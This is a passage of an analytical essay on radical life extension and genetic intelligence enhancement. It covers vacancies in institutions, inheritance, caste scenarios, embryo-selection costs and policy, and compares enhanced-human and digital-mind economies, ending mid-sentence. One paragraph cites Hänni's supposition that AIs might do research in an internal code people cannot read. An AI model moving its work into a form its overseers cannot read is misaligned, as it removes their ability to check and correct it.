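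Institutions that rely on death to create vacancies would nearly stop changing. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life. If none of them retired and each had a 0.2% risk of dying each year, a seat would open about once every 56 years. Congress could address this by setting 18-year terms, which reformers already propose and which would open a seat every two years. Term limits can create vacancies in other institutions too, but the people in office would usually have to agree to them.

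Dictators would not agree. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. Longer life would help some rulers much more than others. If q is a ruler's yearly chance of losing power through a revolt, a coup or anything else except death, the average time left in power is

1 / (q + h)

An 80-year-old ruler has about a 4% chance of dying each year. If the yearly chance of losing power in other ways is 5%, cutting the chance of death to 0.2% raises the average time left in power from 11 years to 19. If the chance of losing power in other ways is only 1%, the average rises from 20 years to 83. The tyrants least likely to be removed would therefore gain the most.

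A dictator's natural death does not usually end the regime, though. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Spain, which became a democracy soon after Franco died, was an exception. A new ruler can still change course, as happened in China after Mao. If Mao had been immortal, China might have waited centuries for that change. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that economic growth tends to change, for better or worse, after an autocrat dies unexpectedly, while the death of a democratic leader makes little difference.

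In democracies, older voters would always outvote the young. The economist James Poterba found that American states with a larger share of old people spent less on each schoolchild. People who expected to live for another 500 years might vote more responsibly on climate change or public debt, since they would have to live with the results. But they would have less reason to give up an advantage to the young.

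Wealth would also stay with the same owners for longer. At present a fortune passes to heirs about once every 30 years, and they divide it, waste some of it and may pay tax. A 40% inheritance tax every 30 years takes about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7%. If owners died every 500 years, the same tax would equal a yearly tax of only about 0.1%. In an economy growing by 2% a year, someone who earned 3% a year on their wealth and reinvested all of it would multiply their share of the economy by about 19 in 300 years. Few people would be so patient, and wars or bad investments would ruin many of those who were. But governments that wanted to limit old fortunes would have to tax wealth or gifts while the owners were alive.

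### New ideas

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while everyone else published about 8% more. The new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors had never worked in the field before.

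Few of the stars controlled grants or edited journals at the time, so they had rarely blocked these newcomers directly. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge them. The effect was weaker where a star's former collaborators still dominated the field.

This is good evidence that long careers at the top can discourage new approaches, but not that science would be better off if its leaders died sooner. The total number of papers changed little, and the field lost whatever the star would have done next. Planck also exaggerated how stubborn old scientists are. David Hull and two colleagues studied how British scientists responded to Darwin and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether they accepted evolution.

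Very long lives would help science by giving researchers time to master several fields. Each generation of scientists has more to learn, and the age at which Nobel laureates did their best work rose by about six years during the twentieth century. Someone with centuries ahead could spend 40 years studying. If an ageing brain causes some of the rigidity of old age, rejuvenation might remove that part. Habit and reputation would remain, so universities would need rules to move people out of influential positions, such as giving a professor a laboratory for 20 years and then a different job.

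### Marriage, children and careers

If two people each had a 0.2% risk of death a year, they would have an average of 250 years together before one of them died. About 1.4% of married American women divorce each year. If that rate held, the average marriage would last about 56 years, and nearly four in five would end in divorce. Long-married couples divorce less often, so the true share might be lower. Still, a promise to stay together for life would cover a much longer time than it does now, and people might prefer contracts they could renew every few decades.

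Parents would lose children more often. Today children usually outlive their parents because they are younger. If age made no difference to the risk of death, a grown child would be as likely to die first as its mother. A mother with two grown children would have a two in three chance of outliving at least one of them, though usually after centuries together. Hardly anyone could count on an inheritance to buy a house, since half of all children would die before a given parent and the rest would typically wait hundreds of years.

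Retirement at 65 would be impossible to pay for, with more than ten retired people for every person aged 20 to 65. Healthy people could keep working, perhaps with a long break every few decades to rest or train for something new, but this would leave fewer openings for younger people. With careers of 45 years, retirement opens up about 2.2% of posts each year. If people left only when they died, the figure would be 0.2%, and a young person who wanted to run a hospital might wait a very long time. New companies and new kinds of work would give some young people another way to advance.

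As More argues, it would be monstrous to let people die to create vacancies when fixed terms and new taxes could do much the same. He points out that nobody would refuse to treat a child's pneumonia because the child might later get in someone's way. But societies would need to adopt such terms and taxes early, before the people who would lose from them had centuries to entrench themselves.

### Long lives and germline change

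Longer lives would delay the shift to a smarter population. As far as anyone knows, large gains in intelligence require genetic changes before birth, so enhanced people would replace the rest only as children were born and older people died. Births and deaths would both slow if people lived longer.

If clinics enhanced every child from 2050 and people kept their present lifespans and retirement ages, enhanced people would be a majority of workers by about 2093. Suppose instead that everyone, including those already alive, had a 0.2% risk of death, that nobody retired, and that births only replaced deaths. After T years, the share of people born since the start would be

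1 − e^(−0.002T)

This reaches one half after 347 years, shortly before 2400.

If nobody died, enhanced people might never become a majority. The formula for an immortal population implies that people born after the founding generation eventually make up a share of f/2, where f is the number of children per woman. With one child per woman, which is more than South Korea's current average, the unenhanced founders would remain half of humanity forever. With 1.5 children, later generations would make up three-quarters, but if only half of them were enhanced, enhanced people would still be about 38% of the population.

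Science would still change much sooner than politics. Even 16 million births a year would produce 320 million enhanced people in 20 years. They could transform physics or medicine while still owning little and being outvoted every time. Long lives would make the transition even slower than Hänni hopes, but a very able minority might not wait three centuries for power.

The conflict would disappear if only germline changes could slow ageing. People born earlier would then die at the usual age, and their enhanced children would take over from them at the usual time. That would be bad for adults now alive, who are paying for research into treatments that work on adults. Enhancing adult brains would also resolve the conflict, but there is even less evidence that this is possible than that ageing can be slowed.

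Enhanced people would eventually face the same problem. If each generation improved on the last, someone born in 2060 with a modest enhancement would be 190 in 2250, in perfect health but far less able than new graduates. People might see fifteen generations overtake them, while today they rarely see more than two or three.

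## Who would get enhancement, and what politics would follow

Later generations would overtake people who live for centuries, and unequal access to enhancement could also leave some people behind others of their own generation. The most pessimistic forecast is that humanity would split into two species. The main rival forecast is that people would be enhanced to many different degrees, with no clear line between them.

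### Silver's two species

The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver described a society split by genetic enhancement in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997). His short version in Times Higher Education, *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998), is set in Washington in 2350. One American in ten is GenRich, a class carrying synthetic genes that laboratories began to add in the twenty-first century. GenRich athletes descend from professional players and GenRich scientists from bright researchers, and each generation adds new genes to the ones it inherited. The GenRich control the economy and the media. Other Americans, called Naturals, do low-paid work, and their state schools teach only the skills those jobs require.

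In Silver's imagined future, a few GenRich people still marry outside their class, although their parents put intense pressure on them not to. Sociologists who survey these couples find that 90% are infertile, mainly because the partners' genes have become incompatible. Scientists in that future predict that by the year 3000 the two classes will be separate species, with no more romantic interest in each other than people now have in chimpanzees.

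For this to happen, enhancement has to stay too expensive for most people, the gains have to build up within the same families, and those families have to marry one another. Silver expects the technology to be expensive for as far ahead as he can see, according to Beliefnet's *the dawn of a second human species* (2000).

A separate species is the least likely part of Silver's forecast. Silver points out that breeders turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within about a hundred generations, but all those dogs can still interbreed. Human populations that lived apart for more than 100,000 years have healthy children together. Two people typically differ at several million places in their DNA, and even an ambitious editing programme would change only hundreds or thousands. Extra or rearranged chromosomes could cause infertility, as they do in mules, but a clinic would have to introduce them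 deliberately. A caste could form even if its members could still have children with other people, though, so the rest of Silver's forecast deserves more attention.

### How far apart families could drift

Suppose that each use of enhancement adds 10 points to a child's expected IQ, roughly the most optimistic figure for choosing among ten embryos, and that children inherit the average of their parents' genetic gains.

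In the first case, a closed group uses enhancement for four generations, or about 120 years, and its members marry only each other. The gains add up, so the group ends up

4 × 10 = 40 points

ahead of everyone else. In the second case, a random fifth of parents use enhancement in each generation and people marry freely. Because chance decides who uses it, users and non-users have equally enhanced ancestors on average. Their children therefore differ by only the latest 10 points, however long this goes on. Meanwhile the average of the whole population rises by

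0.2 × 10 = 2 points a generation,

or 8 points after four generations.

A randomly chosen unenhanced child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen enhanced child about 3% of the time in the first society and nearly a third of the time in the second.

Real families would fall somewhere in between, since parents who were enhanced themselves would be more likely to enhance their children. How far such a family could get ahead depends on whom its members marry. If r is the correlation between partners' intelligence, someone who is D points above average will marry someone who is, on average, r × D points above it. If every descendant also uses enhancement, then

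next generation's lead = present lead × (1 + r)/2 + 10

and the lead approaches a limit of 20/(1 − r).

| Who uses enhancement | Whom they marry | Lead after 4 generations | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same families | Only each other (r = 1) | 40 | No limit |
| The same families | Mostly each other (r = 0.8) | 34 | 100 |
| The same families | As couples do now (r = 0.4) | 25 | 33 |
| The same families | Anyone (r = 0) | 19 | 20 |
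| A random fifth of parents | Anyone | 10 | 10 |

In 2023 Tanya Horwitz and colleagues reviewed a century of research on couples and found correlations between partners of about 0.4 for intelligence and 0.55 for education. At 0.4, a family that used enhancement in every generation would never get much more than 2 standard deviations ahead. The true limit is probably lower, because partners resemble each other partly through their schooling, which their children do not inherit genetically.

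People might become choosier about whom they marry, however, if they could see each other's genetic scores. In India only about 5% of marriages cross caste lines, and genetic studies suggest that many groups have hardly mixed for well over a thousand years. Families and religious custom kept them apart without any technology. But customs can weaken quickly. In the United States, the share of newlyweds who had married someone of another race or ethnicity rose from about 3% in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the last bans on interracial marriage, to 17% in 2015. So Silver's marriage barrier is possible, but it would depend on families enforcing it for centuries.

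### Benson-Tilsen's continuum

Benson-Tilsen, who wants enhancement as protection against AI, thinks castes are quite unlikely within the next few generations and fairly unlikely after that. He explains why in a reply to a reader of *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*.

He expects uptake to be slow and easy to see, because a company can't hide a large network of clinics. Governments would have time to notice growing inequality and respond. The technology would also improve in steps. While a few parents tried the newest method, many others would be starting to use the previous one, so children would be born with many different degrees of enhancement. Some parents would only reduce the risk of disease, others would add a few IQ points, and a few would ask for as much enhancement as they could get.

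Benson-Tilsen also argues that clinics can shift a child's likely intelligence but cannot fix it. He estimates that they can now make use of genetic effects that account for roughly 20% of the variation in IQ. The rest comes from genes that nobody can yet use, from chance events in the womb, from upbringing, and from people's own decisions. He admits that this argument may need numbers. If every enhanced child had exactly the same genetic score, and the score predicted 20% of the variance, the SD among those children would be

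15 × √0.80 ≈ 13.4 points,

which is hardly less than the usual 15. Enhanced children would differ from one another almost as much as other children do.

That works well when the average gain is small. With a gain of 10 points, the two groups would overlap so much that nobody could reliably tell them apart. But iterated embryo selection might add 60 points, and an unenhanced child would then outscore an enhanced one in only about one in 700 pairs. In that case, there would be a continuum only if many parents chose intermediate gains and could afford them.

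Stronger methods would also weaken Silver's idea that gains must build up within families. If a clinic could make an embryo with almost any genome, a poor couple's child could catch up in one step with a child descended from ten generations of GenRich ancestors. The price of the procedure would then matter more relative to ancestry.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that even strong enhancement could cost between $5,000 and $25,000 per embryo, because none of the methods he has studied needs anything that must stay expensive. In *What potent consumer technologies have long remained inaccessible?* (2026), he expects prices to fall after a decade or two, as they did for cars and phones. The rich would get enhancement first, but he thinks this matters little because the technology would improve within years, long before their advantage built up over generations. He asks readers for counterexamples and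 lists some of his own. The most worrying is IVF, which can still cost about $20,000 per baby, though he blames regulation, drug prices and clinics' habits more than the science.

*Unequal access to reprogenetic cognitive enhancement due to consistently high costs* (Heng and Muhsin, 2025) argues that the price will always stay high, which will keep access unequal. The history of IVF supports this so far. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs well under $1,000 today, but a doctor still has to collect a woman's eggs, and nearly 50 years of practice have not made that cheap. If IVG replaced egg collection, Benson-Tilsen could still turn out to be right, though enhancement may remain expensive to buy even if it costs little to produce.

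### Prices, customers and public opinion

Orchid, an American embryo-testing company, charges $2,500 per embryo. For a couple with five embryos and one $20,000 cycle of IVF, the total is

$20,000 + 5 × $2,500 = $32,500.

In return, they could expect about 5.5 IQ points if all five embryos were healthy, and less if some were lost, as is usual. Other companies charge up to $50,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ*. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, doesn't cover IVF, and Live Science (2026) concludes that most Americans cannot afford embryo selection. But $32,500 is no more than many families spend on a few years of private school. At that price, the enhanced would include much of the upper middle class, making them a larger and less exclusive group than Silver's.

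Very few babies have been born so far after this kind of embryo screening. Companies say they have screened thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and Entrepreneur puts the number of babies at dozens or possibly hundreds. Even several hundred would be fewer than one in 1,000 of the babies born in the United States in a year.

IVF accounts for 2.6% of American births but more than 10% of Japanese ones. Japan's public insurance has covered most IVF since 2022, but the share was already about 9% the year before, so coverage explains only part of the difference. Japanese couples also start families late. Nearly all these parents used IVF because they had trouble conceiving, and it is unclear how many fertile couples would go through it for a few IQ points.

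Most people disapprove of enhancing intelligence, at least by gene editing. The Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. In the median country, 70% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 14% thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. India was the main exception, at 64%.

People are more willing when they think about their own children. In a survey of about 6,800 Americans published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked about services that would slightly raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. They told people to assume that they were already using IVF and that the service was free and safe. About 38% said they would probably use embryo screening, 28% gene editing, and 68% a course to prepare the child for entrance tests. People were somewhat more willing when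 told that most others were using the service. A ban could therefore win a vote in most countries and still leave a large minority of parents wanting to break it.

### Gains for everyone and gains in rank

Whether people should mind who gets enhancement depends partly on what the enhancement does. If a smarter scientist finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease, everyone who would have had the disease benefits. A taller child gains mainly by comparison with shorter ones. If every parent bought height, basketball teams would still pick the same children, and families would have to buy longer beds. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes New York subway advertisements for the company Nucleus Genomics that promise both a smarter baby and a taller one.

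Higher intelligence can raise a person's rank relative to others, and it also helps them learn and invent more. A child who would have been average and gains 10 IQ points moves from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. If every other child gains 10 points too, the child moves back to the 50th, and a university with 2,000 places still admits 2,000 students. But the students learn more, and some of what they later invent is useful to people who never went to university.

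It is hard to say whether enhancement would benefit the enhanced person or other people more. The economist Garett Jones argues that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher pay for an individual, but about 6% higher income per head for a country. If so, most of the benefit would go to other people. The national figure is weak evidence, though, because rich countries also feed and educate their children better, which raises test scores. Even if Jones has greatly overestimated the effect, a population with several times as many first-rate scientists should discover more.

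Competition for rank can still use up a lot of money. About 80% of South Korean schoolchildren have private tutoring, partly because their classmates do. Parents who buy their children an advantage do not consider the harm to the children who fall behind as a result. They also have less reason to pay for traits that mainly help strangers, such as honesty. Governments could make enhancement less competitive by subsidising health and general ability but not height, or by making fewer rewards depend on rank.

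### A private market

In a private market, rich parents and the companies that serve them benefit first. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* describes early customers as data-minded people who buy smart rings and yearly full-body scans. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, expects screening to replace sex as the usual way everyone has children. If prices fall as Benson-Tilsen hopes, middle-class parents will benefit next, and people who never use enhancement will still benefit from new medicines and inventions.

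Parents would be free to refuse enhancement for their children, but refusing would become harder. Fechtel describes prospective parents who wonder whether they have done everything they should for their future children. In a 2021 Pew survey, nearly three-quarters of Americans thought that most parents would feel pressure to use gene editing on their babies if it became widespread. The historian Bess (2016), in *Welcome to the Future*, expects people to need constant upgrades to keep up, as they do with software. A child can't upgrade a germline change, so the pressure would fall on the next set of parents. Bess also expects people with similar enhancements to form rival groups, which could replace a single class divide with many smaller divisions.

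Parents are poor judges of what they are buying. A scientist at Herasight promised 9 extra points, but nobody will know for years whether a particular child received them, and even then parents cannot know how clever the child would otherwise have been. WYSU (2026) reports that American professional bodies for genetics and reproductive medicine think such scores are not yet reliable, but companies are already selling them. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as traits such as intelligence.

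Other countries could invite the clinics in, which would bring patients and skilled workers, or subsidise their own citizens to keep them from falling behind. The market is most vulnerable to voters who pay for it indirectly and get nothing. Enhanced people would be a small minority for the first few decades, so everyone else could tax them, demand free access or ban the clinics. If the majority waited too long, a rich class that lived for centuries could hold on to its offices and fortunes, and would have the means and time to prevent such laws.

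### Free enhancement for all

A government could pay for everyone. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so at present prices the bill would be

3,600,000 × $32,500 ≈ $117 billion a year,

or roughly 2% of what the country spends on health. The larger cost would be physical. Millions of women who could conceive without help would have to take hormones and let a doctor collect their eggs. Until IVG makes this unnecessary, even free enhancement would probably reach only a minority.

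Public provision would help poor families most, compared with a private market, but they would gain less than the rich. An essay on a BMJ blog argues that children with the same enhanced genes will still fare differently if only some have good schools and a childhood free of hardship. Polygenic scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, so a government that offered everyone the same test would benefit some groups more, at least until researchers collected better data. It would have to pay for that research and for better schools before equal access did much to equalize the benefits.

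Offering a service free can change behaviour without compulsion. Since 2004 Denmark has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome. Nearly all accept, more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis choose abortion, and in 2019 only 18 children in the country were born with the condition. Refusing enhancement could also be legal, but where nearly everyone accepted it, a couple who refused would have to explain themselves to relatives, doctors and eventually the child. Enhancement through IVF would be much harder for parents than screening during pregnancy, so this pressure would take longer to build.

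Benson-Tilsen supports public money for open research and probably for vouchers, which parents could spend on any genetic choice or on none. He opposes vouchers for particular traits because he does not want officials to decide what children should be like. This safeguard is sensible but would be hard to keep. Taxpayers willing to pay for healthier children might object to paying for taller ones, and a health ministry with a limited budget would want a list of approved traits. Politicians would then argue at each election about which traits to include.

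Public provision would also shift much of the inequality from within countries to between them. Japan or Denmark could afford to enhance every child, while Niger could not afford to enhance even a small share of its children. Poorer governments might accept help, or they might resent a technology that drew their best doctors to richer countries. Publishing the scores and methods would make it cheaper for poorer countries to catch up.

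### Prohibition

The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* reports that more than 40 countries formally prohibit germline modification. Embryo selection, by contrast, changes no genes and is legal in the United States. A ban meant to prevent enhancement would also have to cover selection for intelligence, while probably allowing tests for disease. Clinics could easily evade such a ban, because companies predict intelligence and disease risk from the same genome. A company could give parents the raw data and let them get it scored elsewhere.

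If a ban on enhancement worked, it would help people who would otherwise be left behind and parents who did not want to compete, but everyone would lose the discoveries that enhanced people might have made. Silver doubts that a ban could work. Nuclear weapons cost billions of dollars to develop, and governments control the materials for them, but he thinks anyone with enough money could run an enhancement clinic the size of a small business anywhere in the world.

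He is probably right about embryo selection. Germany's ban on egg donation has long sent couples to clinics in Spain and the Czech Republic, and a polygenic score is a file that anyone can copy. He is less convincing about strong enhancement. Iterated selection would need a skilled laboratory, years of work and reliable follow-up of the children, none of which suits a clinic that has to hide. No scientist since He Jiankui is known to have produced a baby from an edited embryo, although the tools are cheap and his method was not secret.

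If rich families could evade a ban on enhancement, the ban could create the division it was supposed to prevent. South Korea's military government banned private tutoring in 1980, but richer families hired tutors in secret, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Similarly, parents who could afford to travel would go on enhancing their children while everyone else obeyed the law. Governments could punish the parents but could hardly punish the children, and as the number of enhanced children grew, the ban would increasingly seem to protect a privilege of the rich.

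### State programmes and rivalry

Under a state-directed programme, officials decide which children to enhance and for what. They might offer parents money, housing or school places, or the state might use surrogates and raise the children itself, as in the programme Beren imagines. The government gains most, and it may want soldiers or engineers more than happy citizens. Benson-Tilsen warns that a state could also select for obedience. Parents would face stronger pressure than in a market because the state can make a job or a home depend on their choice, much as earlier eugenic programmes pressed people to accept sterilisation.

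Small average gains could matter a great deal to a government. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 10 points, about one in 100 would. A country of 10 million people that raised every child's IQ by 10 points could therefore produce as many people above 145 as an unenhanced country of 70 million. This would tempt small rich states at least as much as large ones. A programme would be easier to start in India, where public support is unusually high, than in Europe.

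Rivals would have time to react, though. A programme for millions of children needs clinics, equipment and staff that foreign governments would notice. If one country began in 2050 and another copied it five years later, the first would have a lead of only five years, and neither would have any enhanced 20-year-olds before 2070. The delay makes it less urgent to start first, and gives diplomats a couple of decades to negotiate limits and inspections. A secret programme with a few thousand children, however, would be much harder to detect, and might be enough to change a country's weapons research.

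The programme's greatest weakness is that the state may lose control of the children once they grow up. A state would pay for their education for 20 years, and a richer country could then recruit them with better salaries. The government might have to stop them from leaving, which would give its cleverest citizens a reason to oppose it. If it placed them in senior posts instead, they might replace the people who had ordered the programme. Rulers who cared mainly about staying in power would therefore have good reason to hesitate before starting one.

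Ordinary voters might also object well before then. In 1984 Singapore's government gave school admissions priority to the children of graduate mothers with three or more children, and offered poorly educated women money to be sterilised after one or two. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 points in that year's election, and the government dropped the school scheme in 1985, even though one party dominated the country and its leader strongly believed in the policy. A dictatorship with no elections could resist objections for longer, but it would have to keep the policy through at least one change of leader before the first large cohort was old enough to be useful.

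## How an enhanced-human economy compares with one of digital minds

A government that paid to enhance its citizens would probably expect faster economic growth. An economy of enhanced humans should be more inventive than today's, and most people could still earn a living. But it would grow far more slowly than an economy of digital minds, so it might not survive long alongside one.

### Ability, pay and invention

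The Finnish army gives conscripts an IQ test, usually when they are about 20. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched the results with European patent applications for about 350,000 men, 4,754 of whom were inventors. Men at the very top of the IQ range were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle. IQ mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. The link also held between brothers close in age, who had mostly grown up in the same home.

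Family background mattered too. Sons of the richest fathers were about ten times as likely to invent as sons of the poorest, although the parents' education and status and the son's own IQ accounted for two-thirds of the effect of having a father near the top. A high IQ also raised the chance of inventing more for men with richer fathers. Enhanced children from poor homes might therefore invent less than their genes would allow.

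The Finnish figures may exaggerate what enhancement would do for a whole society. If companies give research jobs to the most able applicants, some of those applicants' advantage comes from ranking above others, and raising everyone's ability would not create more of these jobs. The figures may also understate the effect, because they count inventors without measuring how good their inventions are, and because strongly enhanced people would be more able than anyone in the sample.

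*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared cognitive ability and pay among Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year, or $57,300, according to Fortune (2023). Above that level, ability plateaued, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the group just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study measured only cognitive skills, so top earners may have been better at something else.

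The Finnish result is better evidence than the Swedish one of how enhancement would affect growth, because an inventor's pay leaves out most of what the invention is worth to other people.

### Test scores and national growth

Several economists have looked for the same effect in whole countries. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, using international school tests in mathematics and science. Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 1.3 to 2 percentage points faster each year. After about 47 years, an extra 1.5 points of growth a year would make a country's income twice what it would otherwise have been.

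The main dispute is whether higher test scores cause economic growth or result from it. Growing countries can afford better schools, and pupils tested in 1995 could not have contributed to growth in 1970. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017), in *America’s Economic Future Does Not Hinge on PISA Scores*, therefore compared test scores from 1964 to 2003 with growth from 1995 to 2014, when more of the pupils were at work. The share of variation in growth explained by scores fell from 57% to 11%.

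Another criticism is that some countries keep weak pupils out of the tests. *Sample Selectivity and the Validity of International Student Achievement Tests in Economic Research* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2011) found that countries which excluded more pupils did score higher, but that correcting for this left the link between scores and growth intact. That doesn't address the problem of timing. However, the later period was shorter and included the 2008 financial crisis, so a weaker link is not surprising even if skills do matter. Skills probably help countries to grow, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

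Research based on national IQ figures is much weaker. In 2002 Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published estimates of average IQ for 185 nations, which were higher for richer countries. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* describes a campaign by the psychologist Rebecca Sear against studies that use the database. She has counted 174 such studies and written to 18 journals, and two papers have been retracted so far. She objects that the samples for some countries contained too many children or rural people to represent the population. In a 2010 critique, Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues could not reproduce the low estimates for African countries. He says newer versions of the database have many of the same flaws.

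Warne (2022) proposes a middle course between accepting all the national IQ estimates and rejecting them all. Some are surely better than others, but measuring how one more IQ point affects national income requires figures that are accurate for most countries. This is another reason to doubt Garett Jones's estimate of 6% per point. The Finnish and Swedish studies and the comparisons of school tests do not depend on the database.

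### When ideas get harder to find

Even if enhanced people have many more ideas, growth may not stay high. Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation like this one, from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023):

new ideas per year = δ × L^γ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If γ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further 1% of progress takes more work than the last. Growth can then stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If it rises at a rate n, the steady growth rate of ideas is

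g = γ × n / (1 − φ)

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives an example where γ is 2/5 and φ is 1/2, so g = 0.8n. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.8%.

Now suppose that enhancement makes every researcher as productive as five present ones, about the gap between the top and the middle of the Finnish range. The growth of ideas jumps to

0.8% × 5^0.4 ≈ 1.5%

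and then falls back as the problems get harder. Half of the extra growth is gone after about a century. In the long run technology is 3.6 times as advanced as it would have been, but it grows by 0.8% a year again. A hundredfold gain would raise growth to about 5%, and half of the extra would disappear within 40 years, because faster progress uses up the easier problems sooner.

To keep growth high, each generation of researchers would have to be more productive than the last. If their productivity doubled every 30 years, growth would settle at about 2.6% a year, but limits on brain size and the supply of useful genes would eventually end the doubling. The model may underestimate enhanced people, because it assumes that one researcher with five times the ability contributes only as much as five ordinary ones. Five ordinary researchers may all fail at a problem that one much better researcher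 could solve.

Progress in this model depends so heavily on population growth that very long lives could become a problem. If people had few children to avoid crowding, the number of researchers would stop growing and progress would slowly fade. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, but it allows for cases in which technological progress makes up for a shrinking population.

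*Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that the limits of human reproduction also limit economic growth. Even if the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, faster than the world's population ever has, the paper's formula gives only 2.4% annual growth in ideas.

Digital researchers remove this limit, because a growing economy can buy more of them. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman says that while the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold, the research workforce behind it had to grow 18-fold. A human workforce that became five times as productive would cover little more than half of that increase, counted in doublings, and would then need to grow again. But if the researchers were programs, a million times more computing power could run a million times more of them. The industry would need only 18 times more, and the rest could speed up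 the next improvement. Shulman concedes that progress would slow if it needed another input that did not grow as fast, such as experiments or factories.

### The two economies side by side

The table compares a mature economy of enhanced humans with the em economy that Hanson derives from the cheap copying of minds. Most of the em column would also apply to trained AI models, except where it depends on ems having once been human.

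| Feature | Enhanced humans | Ems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a new worker | About 20 years | As long as it takes to copy a file, given spare hardware |
| Skills | Each person has to learn them | Every copy has them immediately |
| Thinking speed | About the same as now | Typically 1,000 times faster |
| Running cost | Food, housing and care | Hardware, power and cooling, in proportion to speed |
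| Wages | Well above subsistence | Close to running cost |
| Population growth | A few per cent a year at most | Could double every month |
| Main cause of inequality | Genes, upbringing and old fortunes | Ownership, and whose brain gets copied |
| Lifespan | Centuries, if medicine can stop ageing | No fixed limit, though many copies last only hours |
| People of present-day ability | Workers, though rarely the best | Investors, or dependants |

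Enhanced humans do better in most of the rows that matter to an individual worker, while ems do better in most of those that matter to growth. Wages and growth rates both differ because one economy can produce new workers faster than the other.

### Why slow reproduction keeps wages up

Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) puts recent growth at about 3% a year for the economy and just over 1% for population, so average income rises by nearly 2% a year. Over the last two centuries, the economy grew faster than Thomas Malthus expected and people had fewer children, so population growth did not keep most people poor as he had predicted.

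*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains why people have so few children. A couple can produce only about one child a year, and the child needs about 15 years to mature. Most people also don't try to have as many descendants as possible; a man who did would spend his time donating to sperm banks. So when enhanced engineers earn more, their numbers don't grow quickly enough to push wages back down.

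Ems can be copied without such a delay, so copying keeps their wages close to what they cost to run. Welfare payments would not help for long. Bostrom points out that if a government guaranteed every em an income and let ems copy themselves freely, it would soon go bankrupt however fast its economy grew.

Slow reproduction protects wages for a long time, but perhaps not forever. Suppose 1% of enhanced people want large families, their children want the same, and their numbers double every 30 years. If everyone else's numbers stay level, the large families become the majority after about 200 years, well within one 500-year life. Artificial wombs could speed this up. But people would have several generations to notice the trend and respond, whereas an em population could grow a thousandfold within a year.

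### Work for people of present-day ability

In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Hänni argues that a person with an IQ of 100 would probably stay employable for a long time, even if enhanced people could do every job better. Enhanced people would be expensive to create and would need about as much food as anyone else, so there would never be enough of them to do everything.

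A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a more capable worker costs an employer W a year and does a certain job k times as fast as an ordinary person. The employer will then hire the ordinary person for any wage up to

W / k

An enhanced engineer who can earn $500,000 a year might do bookkeeping five times as fast as an ordinary bookkeeper. An employer would still pay the ordinary bookkeeper up to $100,000 a year, because getting the same work from the engineer would cost at least that much. If an em worked as fast as the engineer but cost $10,000 a year to run, an employer would pay the bookkeeper at most $2,000, which is too little to live on. The em is cheaper than the engineer because its owner can make as many copies as there are jobs.

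Hänni adds that explaining a task to someone takes effort. If AIs did research in an internal code that people could not read, translating part of the work for a human might take more effort than doing it themselves. Enhanced people would have this problem with ordinary colleagues too, but the two groups would share a language and a way of working. Enhanced people would also buy medicines, teaching methods and tools designed for human bodies and minds, many of which would suit ordinary people as well.

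The argument works best for jobs in which a slower worker only takes longer. An average person might not design a safe reactor even in ten years, and employers would not want an average surgeon if a much better one were available. Enhanced engineers might also build narrow machines that did the bookkeeping for almost nothing. Ordinary people could therefore lose many of the best-paid jobs and some routine ones. Hänni is probably right that they would still find work, but perhaps mainly in care, teaching, crafts and other services where people value human company.

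### Ten months to overtake

A slower economy can be a good place to live, provided that a faster one does not displace it. Suppose that a digital sector starts at 0.1% of the size of the biological economy, which would be a little over $100 billion today, and doubles every month. It reaches the same size after m months, where

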